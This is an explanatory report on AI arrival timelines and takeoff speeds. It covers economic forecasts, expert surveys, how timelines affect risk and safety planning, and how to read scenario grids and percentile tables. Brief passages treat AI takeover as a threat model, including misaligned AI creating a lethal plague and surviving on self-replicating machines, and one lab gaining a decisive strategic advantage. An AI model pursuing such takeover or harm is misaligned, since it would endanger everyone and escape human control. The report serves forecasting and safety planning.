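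The exact limits deserve little confidence, since an economy that can expand its capital by 18% a year is unlike any that exists today. Two of the paper's extensions change the outlook for wages without changing the date. In one, production needs a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. If that resource accounts for 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and labour loses its scarcity after 25. In the other, AI also takes over research, so technology improves ever faster and lifts wages again after they collapse. Output in that simulation becomes infinite shortly after year 10. According to the paper, this is unlikely in reality because scarce resources would eventually hold output back.

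### Time to change jobs

In Korinek and Suh's model, workers move to new tasks at once, so nobody is unemployed. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), presents a newer model that includes the search for work. It divides workers into cognitive occupations, such as management and office work, and all others, such as construction. AI directly affects only the cognitive occupations. People who lose those jobs have to look elsewhere, and a software engineer may struggle to become an electrician.

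Each scenario runs to 2030 and combines assumptions about how many tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it, how much it raises productivity, and how often it replaces workers rather than helping them. In the "modest" scenario, GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI. It is 8.3% higher in the "substantial" scenario and 32% higher in the "extreme" one, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030.

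In the extreme scenario, GDP is growing 15% a year by 2030, but nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Compared with a scenario without AI, cognitive wages are 11.5% lower and other wages are 34% higher. Workers' share of national income falls from 60% to 45%, partly because the supply of capital responds slowly, so its owners keep more of the gains for a while. In the long run, once firms have had time to add capital and people to move, the model has a single wage, which AI typically raises.

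Growth in the extreme scenario is much faster than most economists expect, but AI's effect on research adds less than 1% to labour productivity by 2030, partly because research still depends on physical tasks. The authors consider this effect a likely lower bound because the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation that drives Davidson's fast takeoffs. Nearly all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so weak economic effects before then would be poor evidence against the extreme scenario.

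Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) also combines automation with slow adjustment. Like Davidson's model, it bases AI progress on compute, but it adds investment that responds to economic conditions and is costly to adjust. Users can run the simulation online to test how much of the expected growth remains when capital takes time to build.

### What economists and other forecasters expect

Models don't show which assumptions experts find believable. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) give the full results in a paper with the same title. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with strong forecasting records, and 401 members of the American public.

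Respondents forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050, first according to their overall beliefs and then under three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030. The probabilities in the table are the economists' averages.

| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Handle half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day; write literature reviews like a capable PhD student; unload dishwashers in some homes | 39% |
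| Moderate | Handle almost all freelance software jobs that take five days; make rapid advances in solar cells in automated labs; drive taxis anywhere people can | 47% |
| Rapid | Surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks; finish years of research in months or days; help in any home or factory | 14% |

The survey's rapid scenario amounts to a short timeline, with AI that comes close to many definitions of AGI by 2030. Its slow scenario doesn't specify when such AI would arrive, which could be 2032 or 2070. The survey can therefore provide forecasts for short timelines, but not separate forecasts for medium and long ones.

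These are the economists' median forecasts. The last column still assumes rapid progress by 2030. The growth figures are yearly averages for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049.

| Forecast | 2030, slow | 2030, moderate | 2030, rapid | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Growth in labour productivity | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| Unemployment | 5% | 5% | 6% | 6% |
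| Workers' share of income | 55% | 54% | 52% | 45% |
| Median household income | $83,046 | $85,000 | $87,000 | $100,000 |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 8% | 13% | 24% | 62% |

Growth of 3.5% would be high for a rich country, but the United States grew faster than that after the Second World War. Superforecasters expect growth of 4.0% in 2045–2049 under rapid progress, and the AI specialists expect 5.3%. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* puts the figure at around 4% for the experts as a whole. Every group's median is far below the 18% in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios.

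The unemployment rate understates the change in employment because it leaves out people who stop looking for work. Under rapid progress, economists expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050. Under slow progress, they expect it to fall to 59.2%, partly because the population is ageing. Karger and colleagues attribute the 4.2-point difference to AI, or about 10 million lost jobs. But they warn that worlds with rapid and slow AI progress probably differ in other ways too. The figure is therefore closer to the total difference between those worlds than to the effect of AI alone.

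The sample is small, with 147 of the 4,866 invited experts completing the survey. People willing to spend an average of eight hours on a survey may also not represent their profession. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave more weight to under-represented groups. They also suspect that the historical data shown to respondents may have kept forecasts too close to past trends.

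### How much depends on the scenario?

The gap between economists' growth forecasts for different AI scenarios is smaller than their uncertainty within a scenario. Their median growth forecast for 2025–2029 is 1.3 percentage points higher under rapid AI progress than under slow progress. But the typical economist's 80% interval under rapid progress, the range with an 80% chance of containing the true figure, runs from 1.2% to 5.5%. Labour force participation follows a similar pattern. The forecast for 2050 is 4.2 points lower under rapid progress than under slow progress, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports an 80% interval of 45.5% to 61% under rapid progress.

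The researchers also divided up the variance in the forecasts, a measure of their spread. They compared the rapid scenario with the slow and moderate ones combined. These are the results for economists.

| Source of the spread | GDP growth, 2030 | Labour force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
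| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about the scenario | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The AI scenario accounts for only about 5% of the spread in growth forecasts and 4% in participation forecasts. Almost all the disagreement among economists is about what would happen within a given scenario. This contradicts Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and disagree about how fast AI will improve.

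The scenario's share of the overall spread is small partly because economists consider rapid progress unlikely. But even if they gave it a 50% chance, its share for growth would rise only to about 8%, according to a rough calculation from the published figures. Their average forecast wouldn't change much either. Weighting the three medians by the scenarios' probabilities gives growth of about 2.5% a year for 2025–2029. Raising the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 50%, and reducing the others in proportion, brings this to 2.8%.

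In February 2026, members of the Forecasting Research Institute's regular expert panel gave rapid AI progress a higher probability than respondents to the earlier main survey had, but their economic forecasts were much the same.

Economists forecasting under the same scenario may still disagree partly because they imagine different levels of AI capability. In the rapid scenario, for example, one may imagine AI that barely meets the description, while another imagines AI far beyond it. The scenarios also combine thinking with robotics, which could progress at different speeds. The researchers think this had a limited effect, because written explanations showed that most people who departed from the descriptions expected faster progress in thinking than in robotics. All the results come from people who mostly expect AI to have historically familiar effects, so they can't show how much the arrival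 date would matter to someone who expects explosive growth.

### Do adoption delays break the link?

When AI gains an ability may be a poor guide to when it will change the economy. Economists who expected modest growth despite capable AI most often cited slow and uneven adoption. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity measurably. Respondents were told that the survey's scenarios described AI's abilities, and that regulation, social norms or difficulties in fitting AI into businesses could delay its use. The economists clearly took this into account, since their median forecast was that if AI surpasses people at most tasks in 2030, it will help with only 24% of work hours that year.

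Slow adoption can weaken the effect of the timeline, depending on the kind of delay. If firms always take ten years to adopt AI, every economic date moves back by ten years, and the gap between early and late arrivals stays the same. A limit on the speed of adoption can narrow that gap. Suppose firms can hand over at most 3% of all tasks to machines each year. Korinek and Suh's five-year scenario would then take 13 years, because machines still have 39% of tasks to take over. The 20-year scenario would stay the same, since it needs only about 2% a year. The gap between the two would shrink from 15 years to 7, and workers in the faster scenario would have more time for capital to catch up.

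Barriers to automation may weaken as AI improves. Korinek and Suh give the example of a society that prefers human judges at first but might find that hard to defend if AI became demonstrably fairer. Delay also becomes more expensive in their simulation of a government that slows automation to protect wages. The lost output is small at first, but eventually it is almost everything the economy could have produced. Firms and countries that held out would face growing pressure to automate.

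The survey's rapid scenario also removes some of the usual causes of delay. Under its rules, an ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person, and the scenario includes AI that can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. Such AI could do much of the planning that adoption requires, which electric motors could not do for the factories that used them. Adoption would still have to wait for power plants, data centres and robot factories, which take years to build, and for changes in the law.

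Slow adoption also can't easily explain the economists' forecasts for 2050. By then firms would have had 20 years to adopt the AI of 2030, and the economists expect it to help with 62% of work hours. Yet their growth forecast is only 0.2 percentage points higher than their forecast for the late 2020s. They must also expect other limits on growth to last, such as an ageing population, scarce energy or work that still needs people. A forecaster who thinks slow adoption is the only obstacle should accept the economists' cautious forecast for 2030 but expect considerably faster growth at some point before 2050.

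## How do timeline assumptions change forecasts of risk and plans?

The dangers of advanced AI depend on both its arrival date and the speed of takeoff. The arrival date determines how many years people have to prepare, who is likely to be leading AI development, and which institutions and safety methods exist by then. The speed determines how much warning people get, how long they can work on systems close to the dangerous ones, and how many developers are still competing at the end.

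A risk forecast for each arrival date usually combines the effect of the date itself with the effect of how quickly AI improves. Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022) puts the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster at 50% if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2029, 28% for the 2030s, 16% for 2040 to 2059, and 15% for the rest of the century. Even if these figures are right, delaying AGI from the late 2020s to the 2040s might not cut the risk by two-thirds, because forecasters may expect an early AGI to improve very quickly, and a delay alone might not remove the risk that comes from that speed.

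### What the date decides

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) describes the world at three dates when AI might become able to do all AI research and development.

| | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely leader | One of today's leading US companies | Probably the US, perhaps through a new company or a government project, but possibly China | The US or China, about equally likely |
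| Use of AI | Limited in government and in most industries outside software | A decade of spread through the economy and society | Deeply integrated into both |
| Preparation | No binding international agreements and no major US government spending on safety research | Institutions have had time to adapt, but AI propaganda and biological risks have had time to grow | Researchers have had 20 more years to understand the problem |

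If advanced AI arrives later, planners will have more time but will also face new problems. In his essay for Forethought, Ord suggests that by 2035 US export controls may have pushed China into building a strong chip industry of its own, and China may have invaded Taiwan, the West's biggest source of chips. Double-digit unemployment may have changed which regulations voters support. People who warned about AI may have lost influence because nothing catastrophic had happened yet. Ord advises anyone planning for a late arrival to rely less on methods tailored to today's companies and governments.

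Superintelligence that arrives early might have one safety advantage, because it is especially likely to come from today's methods. Today's systems learn from human text, which gives them a detailed understanding of human values and may make it easier to train them to act on those values. An AI that had learned from scratch to win strategy games would probably be harder to train this way. Forethought still expects the risk of an AI takeover to be lower on longer timelines.

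The reason superintelligence arrives when it does also matters. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* introduces "AI 2040: Plan A", in which Kokotajlo's team imagines a verified deal between the US and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. AI in this scenario is so capable that only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, so researchers would have years to study powerful systems before superintelligence arrived. If superintelligence took until 2040 only because the research was difficult, they might not have such systems to study until shortly before then.

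### What the speed decides

The *Takeoff speeds report* lists five strategic consequences of takeoff speed, each of which holds only if other things are equal:

- **Warning.** A fast takeoff leaves less time between clear evidence of danger and the point of no return, and fewer people will be paying attention.
- **Safety research.** Researchers have less time to work on AI that resembles the dangerous systems but is not yet dangerous itself. Davidson expects this work to be particularly useful.
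- **Concentration of power.** AI progress has less time to spread around the world, so fewer developers matter. One of them is more likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination.
- **A changed world.** In a slow takeoff, weaker AI has time to alter world politics or the balance between attack and defence in cybersecurity before AGI arrives. This may be a reason to build general influence instead of making specific plans.
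- **The date itself.** A faster takeoff means a later AGI if the training requirement stays the same.

The second consequence is especially important for AI companies' plans. Cotra said in an interview with Robert Wiblin that essentially all the leading companies intend to use early transformative AI to solve the problems it creates. Once AI begins to automate AI research, they would move much of the AI's labour from making AI more capable to protecting people from it. This plan requires a period in which AI is capable enough to help and people can still control it. A two-month takeoff might leave almost no such period, however late it began.

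Time during takeoff may therefore be worth more than time before it. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* builds on this idea, arguing that a slow takeoff is safer and that it is more likely if AGI comes early. People should therefore be willing, it argues, to give up some time before takeoff for more time during it.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how much time before takeoff people give up for each extra year during it. In the earlier invented example, faster growth at first and slower growth later started the takeoff five years sooner and made it one year longer. That would be worthwhile only if a year during takeoff were worth more than five years before it. With the wider gap, takeoff also began five years sooner but lasted two years longer, so a year during takeoff would need to be worth more than only two and a half years before it. Both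 changes slowed the takeoff, but Forethought expects takeoffs that start early to be faster. In that case, hurrying would leave people with less time both before and during takeoff.

### The same date with different takeoffs

In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra isolates the effect of speed by assuming that AI automates scientific thinking in mid-2028 and varying only what follows. In her fast version, AI spends months improving itself while physical technology barely changes, and then physical technology quickly makes centuries' worth of progress. In her slow version, AI can't improve itself this quickly until machines also do the physical work it depends on, such as making chips. People would therefore see changes in the physical world before AI could do all of science.

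This table shows what follows from three invented rates of progress.

| Years of progress per calendar year | Value of a six-month lead | Progress that a one-year pause postpones |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 200 years | 400 years |
| 10 | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 1 year |

Cotra thinks a country whose six-month lead in AI gave it a lead of centuries in weapons technology could probably impose its will on everyone else. A five-year lead in weapons technology would be valuable but might not be enough to dominate a rival with nuclear weapons. The table also assumes that the leader can build what it invents and that nobody steals the designs, so it probably overstates the advantage at every rate.

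Views on extinction differ for similar reasons. In the fast scenario, misaligned AI could easily create a plague that killed everyone, and it could survive without people by running on self-replicating machines. If technology advanced no faster than before, AI would still depend on human workers for electricity and chips, so killing them would also shut down the AI.

People who agree that AGI will arrive in 2028 can still disagree about whether to delay it, because the case for slowing down also depends on how fast they expect technology to advance afterward. Cotra would welcome an extra year or two to adjust to the technology of 2100 before dealing with that of 2200. Someone who expects AI only to keep research going at its old pace would see a pause as giving up ordinary progress for little extra safety.

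As Cotra acknowledges, people who expect a slower takeoff probably also expect automated science to come later, with more acceleration before it. Their risk estimates would therefore reflect extra years of preparation and a world that AI had already changed. Comparing these estimates with those of people who expect a fast takeoff would not isolate the effect of takeoff speed.

### Weighing a plan across timelines

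Planners don't know which timeline they are on, so they have to consider what each plan would achieve on all of them. The expected value of a plan is

value of a plan = sum over timelines of (probability of the timeline × difference the plan makes there)

Suppose a funder can pay either for emergency research on today's AI systems or for a programme to train new researchers. The table uses invented numbers, and the last two columns show by how many percentage points each plan reduces the risk of an AI takeover.

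| Arrival | Probability | Emergency research | Training programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 2.5 | 0 |
| 2035 | 50% | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 2045 | 30% | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Emergency research is worth 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73 points, and the training programme is worth 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65. Emergency research is the better choice even though there is an 80% chance of a timeline on which the training programme would do more. A funder who planned only for the most likely timeline would mistakenly choose the training programme.

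### Should safety work start now or grow first?

Planners call the difference a plan can make on a given timeline its leverage. Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that detailed safety research was usually better left until later. He reasoned that people are "nearsighted" about time, so early researchers may study the wrong risk, attempt the wrong solution or do work that others would have done anyway. He thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

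Other work is more valuable when it starts early. The sooner people find a better direction and switch to it, the longer it helps. Skills learned early are useful for more years, and an hour spent recruiting might lead to a hundred hours of later work. Ord thought work on growth or on choosing a direction could be worth ten times as much if done early. He was less sure about research that must be done in a fixed order, which may also need an early start.

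Ord relied on a survey whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers, which left 25 to 35 years for growth. His argument is much weaker if only a few years remain. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community, which supports much of this work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, it would be 1.2 to 1.6 times as large after two years, 2.6 to 9.3 times after ten, and 7 to 87 times after twenty.

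Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that early AI might deserve more attention than its probability suggested. He compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in the 50 years after that. He assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total work on it adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. An extra researcher-year is therefore worth ten times as much on a problem that will receive 100 researcher-years in total as on one that will receive 1,000.

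Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied the estimates. The median estimate was that AI was 0.22 times as likely to arrive soon as later. But work aimed at early AI would be 1.5 times as relevant, because people could see the problem more clearly, and a late arrival would leave time for ten times as much total work. This gives

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

so extra work on the less likely case was about three times as valuable.

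Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that work attracts more work, so that a 1% increase in all the research done so far leads to a 1% increase in the final total. The comparison then depends on how much work people have already done on each problem. The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, or about 1.5 to 1 in favour of the later case. He expected the truth to lie between the two models.

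The estimates varied so much that the choice of expert could reverse the result. In the first model, combining the lowest estimates gives 0.12 and combining the highest gives 153. The medians are also out of date, since many forecasters no longer consider an early arrival unlikely. If both cases were equally probable and the other estimates stayed the same, the two models would give 15 and 3, and both results would favour work on early AI.

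### Arguments for favouring short timelines

Multiplier's *Timelines to what?* summarises two arguments from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Short timelines are neglected, because on longer ones world leaders and many others will probably start working on the problem. They are also easier to plan for, because people probably already know which companies, countries, political leaders and training methods will be important.

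The article also argues that planners should ask when people will make the most important decisions about AI, which may be well after AI reaches a given ability. Greenblatt forecasts roughly a 25% chance of fully automated AI research by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031, but he places 40% of the decisions' importance after 2036. Multiplier then weights each period by a rough guess at leverage.

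| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Multiplier applies this to someone considering a master's degree in 2027 and 2028 that would make them 40% more effective until 2036. Before weighting, working throughout is worth 15 + 25 + 20 = 60, while the degree is worth 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63. After weighting, working is worth 87 and the degree about 60.

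The leverage figures crudely reuse answers to a slightly different survey question, and Multiplier says they could be totally wrong. But early leverage doesn't need to be as high as 3 for the degree to be the worse choice. The student gives up 15 points of early work to gain 18 later, so any early leverage above 1.2 is enough.

Ord's essay for Forethought estimates the value of writing a book, which takes about five years to have an effect. He sees a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives within that time, so the book keeps 80% of its value. Comparing the book with direct safety work is harder if that work has more leverage on the early timeline. If direct work is worth 3 units on the early timeline and 1 on later ones, it is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 on average. The book would then have to be worth at least 1.4 / 0.8 = 1.75 units when it comes in time. Ord thinks people's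 best option is often several times better than their second best, so many slow projects could pass this test.

### Arguments for longer timelines

Forethought accepts that short timelines are neglected and riskier. It adds that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is likely to go well, a point it thinks others have overlooked. Two researchers, Mia and Will, estimated the value of a future without a takeover on a scale where 1 is close to the best possible future.

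| Arrival | Mia | Will |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

(Mia's inputs for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, but this doesn't change the order.)

Their estimates differ by a factor of three to five, largely because Will is much less confident that the people in power will have good enough values. But both rate 2035 highest, at about 30% and 50% above 2027. In the example of the two plans, emergency research comes out slightly ahead on Mia's estimates (0.78 to 0.74), while the training programme comes out ahead on Will's (0.92 to 0.84).

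The middle date does best partly because date and speed have opposite effects on the concentration of power. This table multiplies out Mia's estimates of the chance that fewer than 20 people end up controlling almost everything.

| Source of the risk | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US dominance followed by a takeover from within | 18.7% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| Chinese dominance | 5% | 15% | 25% |
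| Total | 23.7% | 20.5% | 27.5% |

The American risk falls partly because Mia expects a slower takeoff and a better-prepared world at later dates. The Chinese risk rises because a later date gives China more time to catch up. The estimate of the Chinese risk also depends on a rough guess that Chinese dominance would lead to such extreme concentration about half the time. The researchers say they could easily have rated short timelines highest on a different day, so the exact ranking deserves little weight. Their broader point, that the value of success varies with the date, doesn't depend on these numbers.

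Their advice varies with the kind of work. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should probably plan for the shorter end of a 2-to-10-year range if they want to prevent an AI takeover. Funders should plan for the longer end, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years. A slower takeoff might also let them pay for large amounts of AI labour under human control. Work on improving the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, can have the most effect if timelines are longer than ten years, because humanity is then more likely to avoid a takeover and benefit from that work.

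Some projects suit longer timelines because they take years to have an effect. School pupils need time to become researchers, and candidates for junior political office need time to reach influential positions. A strong AI safety community in China would also take a long time to build, and would matter more if China were leading in AI by then. By contrast, detailed plans that use existing safety techniques are most valuable if AI arrives by 2027.

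How much to favour short timelines also depends on how many people are already working on them, because leverage falls as more people work on the same scenario. Ord recommends that governments, universities and civil society do more to prepare for an early arrival. But he suspects that professionals already working on AI risk may be betting too heavily on short timelines and undervaluing projects that take five years or more. In a later interview with Wiblin, he agrees that work on short timelines has special advantages, but still argues for a balanced portfolio. Multiplier favours short timelines more strongly, but is unsure whether the field's current division of effort is far from what its own weighting implies.

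## How should a scenario grid be read?

Planners who compare short, medium and long timelines need a probability for each one, but scenario grids usually leave these out. Each cell shows only what a model predicts under certain assumptions. Before using a grid, readers have to estimate how likely its cells are and check what its rows, columns and dates mean.

### Adding probabilities to the cells

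In Davidson's grid, the best-guess takeoff for economic tasks lasts 3.7 years on the short timeline, 5.0 years on the medium one and 15.7 years on the long one. Suppose a reader gives these timelines probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%. The average takeoff is then

0.3 × 3.7 + 0.5 × 5.0 + 0.2 × 15.7 = 6.75 years

If the reader later decides that AI will probably arrive early and changes the probabilities to 60%, 30% and 10%, the average becomes

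0.6 × 3.7 + 0.3 × 5.0 + 0.1 × 15.7 ≈ 5.3 years

The forecast is almost a year and a half shorter, although every cell is the same. These probabilities are invented, and another reader could reasonably choose different ones.

Planning for the average would also mean preparing for a takeoff that none of the three timelines produces. In the first calculation, the average is 6.75 years, but if the cells were exactly right, there would be an 80% chance of a takeoff lasting five years or less and a 20% chance of one lasting almost 16. The long timeline accounts for nearly half of the average, even though its probability is only 20%.

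Forecasters can also assign probabilities to individual simulations. Brendan Halstead did this in the August 2026 update by Lifland and colleagues. With his inputs, the AI Futures Model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident, so he lowered the figures to 60% and 80% and reweighted the simulations to match his view of the arrival date. This table shows a coarse version of the calculation with only three periods.

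| Automated Coder arrives | Share of simulations | Halstead's probability | Weight of each simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 70% | 60% | 0.86 |
| 2030 to 2034 | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| 2035 or later | 10% | 20% | 2 |

A late simulation now counts more than twice as much as an early one. If late simulations tend to have slower takeoffs, the overall takeoff forecast slows down too. (Halstead also adjusted the takeoffs themselves. For example, he randomly gave each simulation a maximum takeoff of two, five or ten years, or none, to allow for faster chip production.)

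A "best guess" cell comes from a single run with central inputs, so it is not an average. On the medium timeline, that run gives a takeoff of 5.0 years. When Davidson drew the inputs at random, the median takeoff was 2.9 years and the mean was 5.1. According to Davidson, the median fell to about four years because ruling out impossible combinations removed many wide gaps, and then to about three after allowing for the possibility that AI research is much easier to automate than other work. The mean is higher than the median because a few simulations have very long takeoffs.

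Long takeoffs have a similar effect within a single row. If the medium timeline's aggressive and conservative results (0.4 and 27.0 years) are each given a 5% chance, the row's average rises from 5.0 to 5.9 years, because the conservative result is much further from the best guess than the aggressive one.

Arrival dates can be lopsided in the same way. *Takeoff speeds update*, a LessWrong post that updates Davidson's model with newer data on computing power and algorithms, gives 2026 for full automation with aggressive settings, 2027 or 2028 in the central scenario, and 2035 with conservative settings. The mean is 2030, at least two years later than the central scenario.

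Epoch AI recommends the random simulations as a summary of which scenarios are most plausible under the model.

### Rows of percentiles

The results of those random simulations also come in a table that is easy to mistake for a scenario grid. Each row is a percentile, and each column is a different quantity. These are some of the figures for economic tasks, with the fourth column added to show the difference between the two dates.

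| Percentile | AI can automate 20% of tasks | AI can automate 100% of tasks | Years between the dates | Takeoff length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2027.7 | 2029.6 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| 20% | 2030.0 | 2032.7 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 2038.3 | 2043.3 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| 80% | 2058.8 | 2070.3 | 11.5 | 7.6 |
| Mean | 2046.5 | 2051.5 | 5.0 | 5.1 |

A row of the grid doesn't describe a single simulation, because the percentiles for each quantity are separate, as Davidson explains in a note to a similar table. In the 50% row, the dates for 20% and 100% automation are 2038 and 2043, five years apart, but the median takeoff is only 2.9 years. The simulation with the median date for 20% automation is usually not the one with the median date for 100%, and neither has to have the median takeoff.

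Three invented simulations are enough to produce the same mismatch.

| Simulation | 20% of tasks | 100% of tasks | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2035 | 2043 | 8 years |
| B | 2038 | 2041 | 3 years |
| C | 2050 | 2052 | 2 years |

The median date for 20% automation is 2038, from simulation B. The median date for 100% automation is 2043, from simulation A. These dates are five years apart, but the median takeoff is three years, and no simulation has a five-year takeoff.

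Means don't have this problem, because the difference between two mean dates always equals the mean of the differences, as long as both cover the same simulations. In the Full Takeoff Model's results, the mean dates are 5.0 years apart and the mean takeoff lasts 5.1 years. The discrepancy may come from rounding or from how simulations that run past 2100 are treated.

The takeoff column also leaves out the 11% of simulations in which AI can't automate everything before 2100, but this explains only a small part of the mismatch in the 50% row. Even if every missing simulation had a very long takeoff, the overall median would rise only to the column's 56th percentile (50 ÷ 89), which is roughly 3.5 years.

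The 10% row is especially easy to misread because it puts an early arrival next to a short takeoff. The row would look the same even if the shortest takeoffs all came from simulations with late arrivals, so it doesn't mean that takeoff lasts 0.8 years if full automation comes in 2029. Finding the typical takeoff for an early arrival would require filtering the simulations by arrival date.

Davidson's median doubling times five years before full automation are 2.7 years for operations per dollar, 2.4 years for software efficiency and 8.4 years for world output, but here too, no single simulation has to contain all three. When a row comes from one run of a model, as in Davidson's grid of short, medium and long timelines, its figures do belong together.

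### Unlikely corners

The corners of a grid combine extreme settings, and such combinations can be very unlikely. Suppose an input counts as "aggressive" if its value is among the 10% most favourable to a fast takeoff. If the inputs are independent, the chance that four of them are all aggressive is 0.1^4, or one in 10,000. Davidson ran 10,000 simulations, so he could expect about one with that combination. He lists seven inputs as the most important for takeoff speed, and the chance that all seven are aggressive would be one in ten million.

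Correlations between inputs can make these combinations much more likely. If the first input has a 10% chance of being aggressive, and each later input has a 50% chance when all the earlier ones are aggressive, the chance that all four are aggressive is 0.1 × 0.5^3, or 1.25%. That is 125 times the 0.01% chance for four independent inputs at 10% each. Davidson expects fast growth of investment in one area of AI to go with fast growth in the others, so it makes sense to set all the investment inputs high together. Combining them with unusually good returns to software research needs a separate justification.

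However, an unlikely set of inputs can give a much less unlikely result, because a takeoff can be short without every input being extreme. On the medium timeline, Davidson's aggressive settings give a takeoff of 0.4 years. In the random simulations, 1% of takeoffs last 0.3 years or less and 10% last 0.8 years or less, so between 1% and 10% are as short as 0.4 years. According to Davidson, most takeoffs of under a year come from a narrow gap combined with plenty of room to use a larger share of the world's chips, or from AI having already automated much of AI research by the time the takeoff begins.

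The conservative result of 27 years is close to the 99th percentile of the simulations, which is 28 years, so readers should not give each of the three columns a third of the probability. Equal weights for the medium timeline would give an average takeoff of 10.8 years, about twice the mean of the simulations.

Some corners of a grid are impossible because the rows and columns depend on the same facts. Suppose one corner combines a low training requirement for AGI, 10^30 FLOP, with a wide gap, so that AI able to do 20% of tasks needs six orders of magnitude less. That AI would need a training run of only 10^24 FLOP, which is less than developers had already used when Davidson wrote. The person making the grid has to change one of the two numbers.

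Narrowing the gap to three orders of magnitude keeps the scenario in the short row but, at half an order of magnitude a year, cuts the takeoff from 12 years to 6. Raising the training requirement instead keeps the slow takeoff but moves the scenario to a later row. In his strongest case for a slow takeoff, Davidson suggests using the size of the gap to set a lower limit on the requirement. He thinks 10^27 FLOP is not enough to train AI that can do 20% of tasks. If so, a gap of six orders of magnitude puts the requirement for AGI above 10^33 FLOP. Someone with good evidence for a wide gap should therefore leave the impossible corner empty and give more probability to later arrivals.

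### Conditions outside the table

A condition that applies to every cell often appears only in a note or in the wording of a survey question. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of its expert panel from April and May 2026. The median expert expected AGI in 2050, but only on the assumption that it arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought had an 80% chance. The overall chance of AGI by a given year is therefore

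chance by that year = 80% × chance by that year if AGI arrives before 2100

| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the overall median is roughly 2057 or 2058. This date is approximate, because the calculation assumes the chance rises steadily between those years and combines median answers to two different questions. But it is seven or eight years later than the 2050 a reader might copy into a grid.

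The effect of such a condition grows quickly as the event becomes less likely. If the experts had put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 60%, the overall median would have been later than 2065. If they had put it below 50%, the overall median would not have fallen in this century at all, even though the conditional median would still have been 2050.

The AI Futures Project now assumes in its forecasts that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Lifland and colleagues admit that this was unclear before August 2026. They had implied in their supplementary materials that they allowed for such slowdowns, but in practice some of them had assumed there would be none. Differences between the group's older and newer dates may therefore come partly from a change in what they were forecasting.

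Halstead's 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 shows how much this condition could matter. Suppose there is a 25% chance that governments slow AI down, and that the milestone then has only a 20% chance of arriving by that date. The overall chance is

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%

His forecast would go from better than even to exactly even, without any change in his view of the technology.

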